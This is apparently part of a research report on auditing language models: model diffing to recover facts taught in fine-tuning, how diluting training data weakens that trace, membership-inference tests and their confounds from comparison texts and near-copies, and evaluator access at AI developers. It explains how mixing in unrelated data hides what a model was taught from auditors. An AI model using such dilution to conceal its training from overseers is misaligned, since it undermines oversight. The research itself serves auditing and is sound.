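Mixing unrelated text into the training data makes it harder to work out what a model was taught. Minder and colleagues added ordinary web pages to their 40,000 documents. Adding 4,000 pages made the trace much weaker, and with 40,000, their agent no longer scored above 2 on average. Using fewer documents also weakened the trace. In both cases the model tended to believe the false facts less, which may explain part of the weakening. Kocher and colleagues repeated the dilution test on a model with 1.7 billion weights, and Diff Mining found more relevant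 words than activation differences did at every level of dilution. It still worked with 80,000 web pages, when a third of the documents were about baking. One reason is that it can detect tokens that have become more likely but are still too improbable to affect what the model writes.

None of these results comes close to one or two exposures. The smallest set with a stated size was the 100 news stories, which all described the same event. Log probability tracking can detect the change from a single fine-tuning step on one example, but detecting a change is easier than working out what the model was taught.

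The methods probably differ in how well they would work after a small update. Contrastive decoding depends on the size of the change, because its score equals the old log probability plus (1 + β) times the gain. With β = 1, a gain of 0.1 becomes 0.2, which makes a token only 22% more likely than it was in the old version. With β = 10, the highest value Brzozowski and colleagues tried, the token becomes three times as likely, but so does any token that rose by the same amount for an unrelated reason. Diff Mining uses only the ranking of tokens by how much they rose, so a tiny update could in principle give as clear a list as a large one. After a single step on the ferry sentence, "Corrow" might be on that list, or common words such as "the" and "at" might take its place. Testing this would take little compute.

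Pretraining is a much harder case. In a run like Olmo 3's, about 4 billion tokens of training separate two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. A 1,700-token document would be one part in 2.4 million of that, compared with one part in three in the most diluted baking test, so an auditor comparing the checkpoints would mostly see the effects of other documents.

### Testing for a particular text

Membership inference does not require an earlier version of the model. In the simplest form, the auditor measures the model's loss on the suspected text and concludes that the text was in the training data if the loss is low enough. Deciding what counts as low is difficult because any good model has a low loss on a plain sentence. The auditor therefore needs to know what the loss would have been if the model had not been trained on the text.

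Researchers who can train comparison models can sometimes detect even a single exposure to a text. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 128 copies of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights on news articles, randomly including or leaving out each target article. This gave them the expected loss for each article with and without one exposure. When they compared each article's loss with its own expected values, they could tell the two cases apart almost perfectly, with an AUC of about 0.995. When they used one threshold for all the articles, the AUC was 0.87, because some articles are easier to predict than others.

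Nobody can afford to pretrain a large model 128 times. A single exposure also has a much weaker effect in pretraining, which is why the detectors in Hubble barely beat guessing on texts the model had seen once. Auditors of pretrained models usually compare the suspected texts with others they believe were absent from the training data, which introduces new errors.

### How comparison texts inflate success

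Nik Khah measured these errors on sentences with a known number of exact copies in the training data. The suspected sentences came from the middle of six classic novels. Most of the comparison sentences were copies with one word changed, such as "cottage" for "house", and a search confirmed that none of them appeared in the training data.

For a model with 1 billion weights, the loss test had an AUC of 0.66 on sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 with 10 to 99 and 0.57 with 100 to 999. The differences are within the margin of error, but if memory explained the scores, they should rise with the number of copies. These modest scores are probably due in large part to the original author's choice of words. The model had a lower loss on the original than on the altered version in over 90% of pairs, by about the same margin whether the original had one copy or a hundred.

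The test did better on twelve famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies, where the AUC was 0.83. When Nik Khah replaced the altered lines with newly composed prose in a different style, the AUC rose to 0.94, although the model and the famous lines were the same. Some of the detector's success therefore came from telling one style from another. Differences in date, topic or length can have the same effect. For example, if all the suspected articles are older than the comparison articles, a detector can separate them by date without detecting whether the model was trained on them.

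To avoid comparing different sentences, Nik Khah ran the same 747 sentences through two families of models, OLMo-2 and Pythia, which had trained on different collections. If exposure matters, the family that saw a sentence more often should predict it better. Within each book, this effect was very weak. The rank correlation was −0.08 for models with about 7 billion weights, where −1 would be a perfect relationship, so exposure explained less than 1% of the variation. Across the six books, the correlation was −0.94, but it weakened to −0.49 in the larger pair of models, even though memorisation normally grows with size. The correlation across books may therefore reflect one family being better at predicting certain authors, rather than memorisation.

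This comparison can't measure the effect of thousands of copies, because sentences that common are famous and appear many times in both collections. The faint effect at lower counts may be specific to sentences of 10 to 16 words. Hubble's detectors did well on longer texts after 64 copies, and its researchers had chosen at random which texts to include.

### The problem of near-copies

A positive result can be wrong even when the comparison texts are good. Liu and colleagues studied news articles that exist in slightly different versions, often because newspapers reprint an agency's story. They set the threshold so that the test would wrongly flag 1% of articles when the training data contained neither the article nor a near-copy. When they trained on a near-copy but not the article itself, the test flagged the article 99.7% of the time.

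In the clean case, a positive result was about 62 times as likely if the article had been in the training data as if it had not. When a near-copy was present, it was equally likely either way, and so was worthless as evidence about that exact article. An auditor rarely knows which case applies. If a share π of the absent articles have near-copies in the training data, then

false positive rate = (1 − π) × 1% + π × 99.7%

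With π at only a tenth, the test would wrongly flag about 11% of absent articles.

Liu and colleagues removed near-copies with a similarity above 0.8 and retrained the model, but the looser copies that remained still caused false positive rates of 92% to 99% at a threshold meant to give 5%. Paraphrases that shared little wording raised the rate only to 10%. This agrees with Shilov and colleagues' finding that near-copies strengthen memory mainly through shared tokens.

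In a similar experiment on Wikipedia passages, an auditor who knew that near-copies were present, and set the threshold accordingly, could still tell almost perfectly whether the model had also trained on the exact passage. An auditor without that knowledge can claim only that the model trained on this text or something very close to it. For the news articles, the test supported that weaker claim with an AUC of 0.98. This may be enough for a publisher who wants to know whether a developer used a story, but it doesn't show which newspaper's copy the developer used. A copyright holder can avoid the problem by planting invented facts that appear nowhere else, as Cui and colleagues did, but only before the developer collects the text.

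### What outside evaluators can see

Ordinary customers can use few of these methods. Contrastive decoding needs the probabilities of all tokens from both versions of the model, but most public services return few log probabilities or none. Anyone can compare the weights of an openly published model if the original version is also public. An outside evaluator studying a closed model depends on what the developer agrees to share.

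Two developers have announced arrangements of this kind. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said that six people from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, now have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic may require narrow redactions in their reports but can't block publication. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering an agreed area of work. The four organisations can publish their own findings, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

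Model diffing depends mainly on whether an evaluator can run earlier checkpoints as well as the current model. If the evaluator suspects that the model was trained on a particular text, access to the training data would help even more, because the evaluator could search for the text and its near-copies instead of inferring their presence from the loss.
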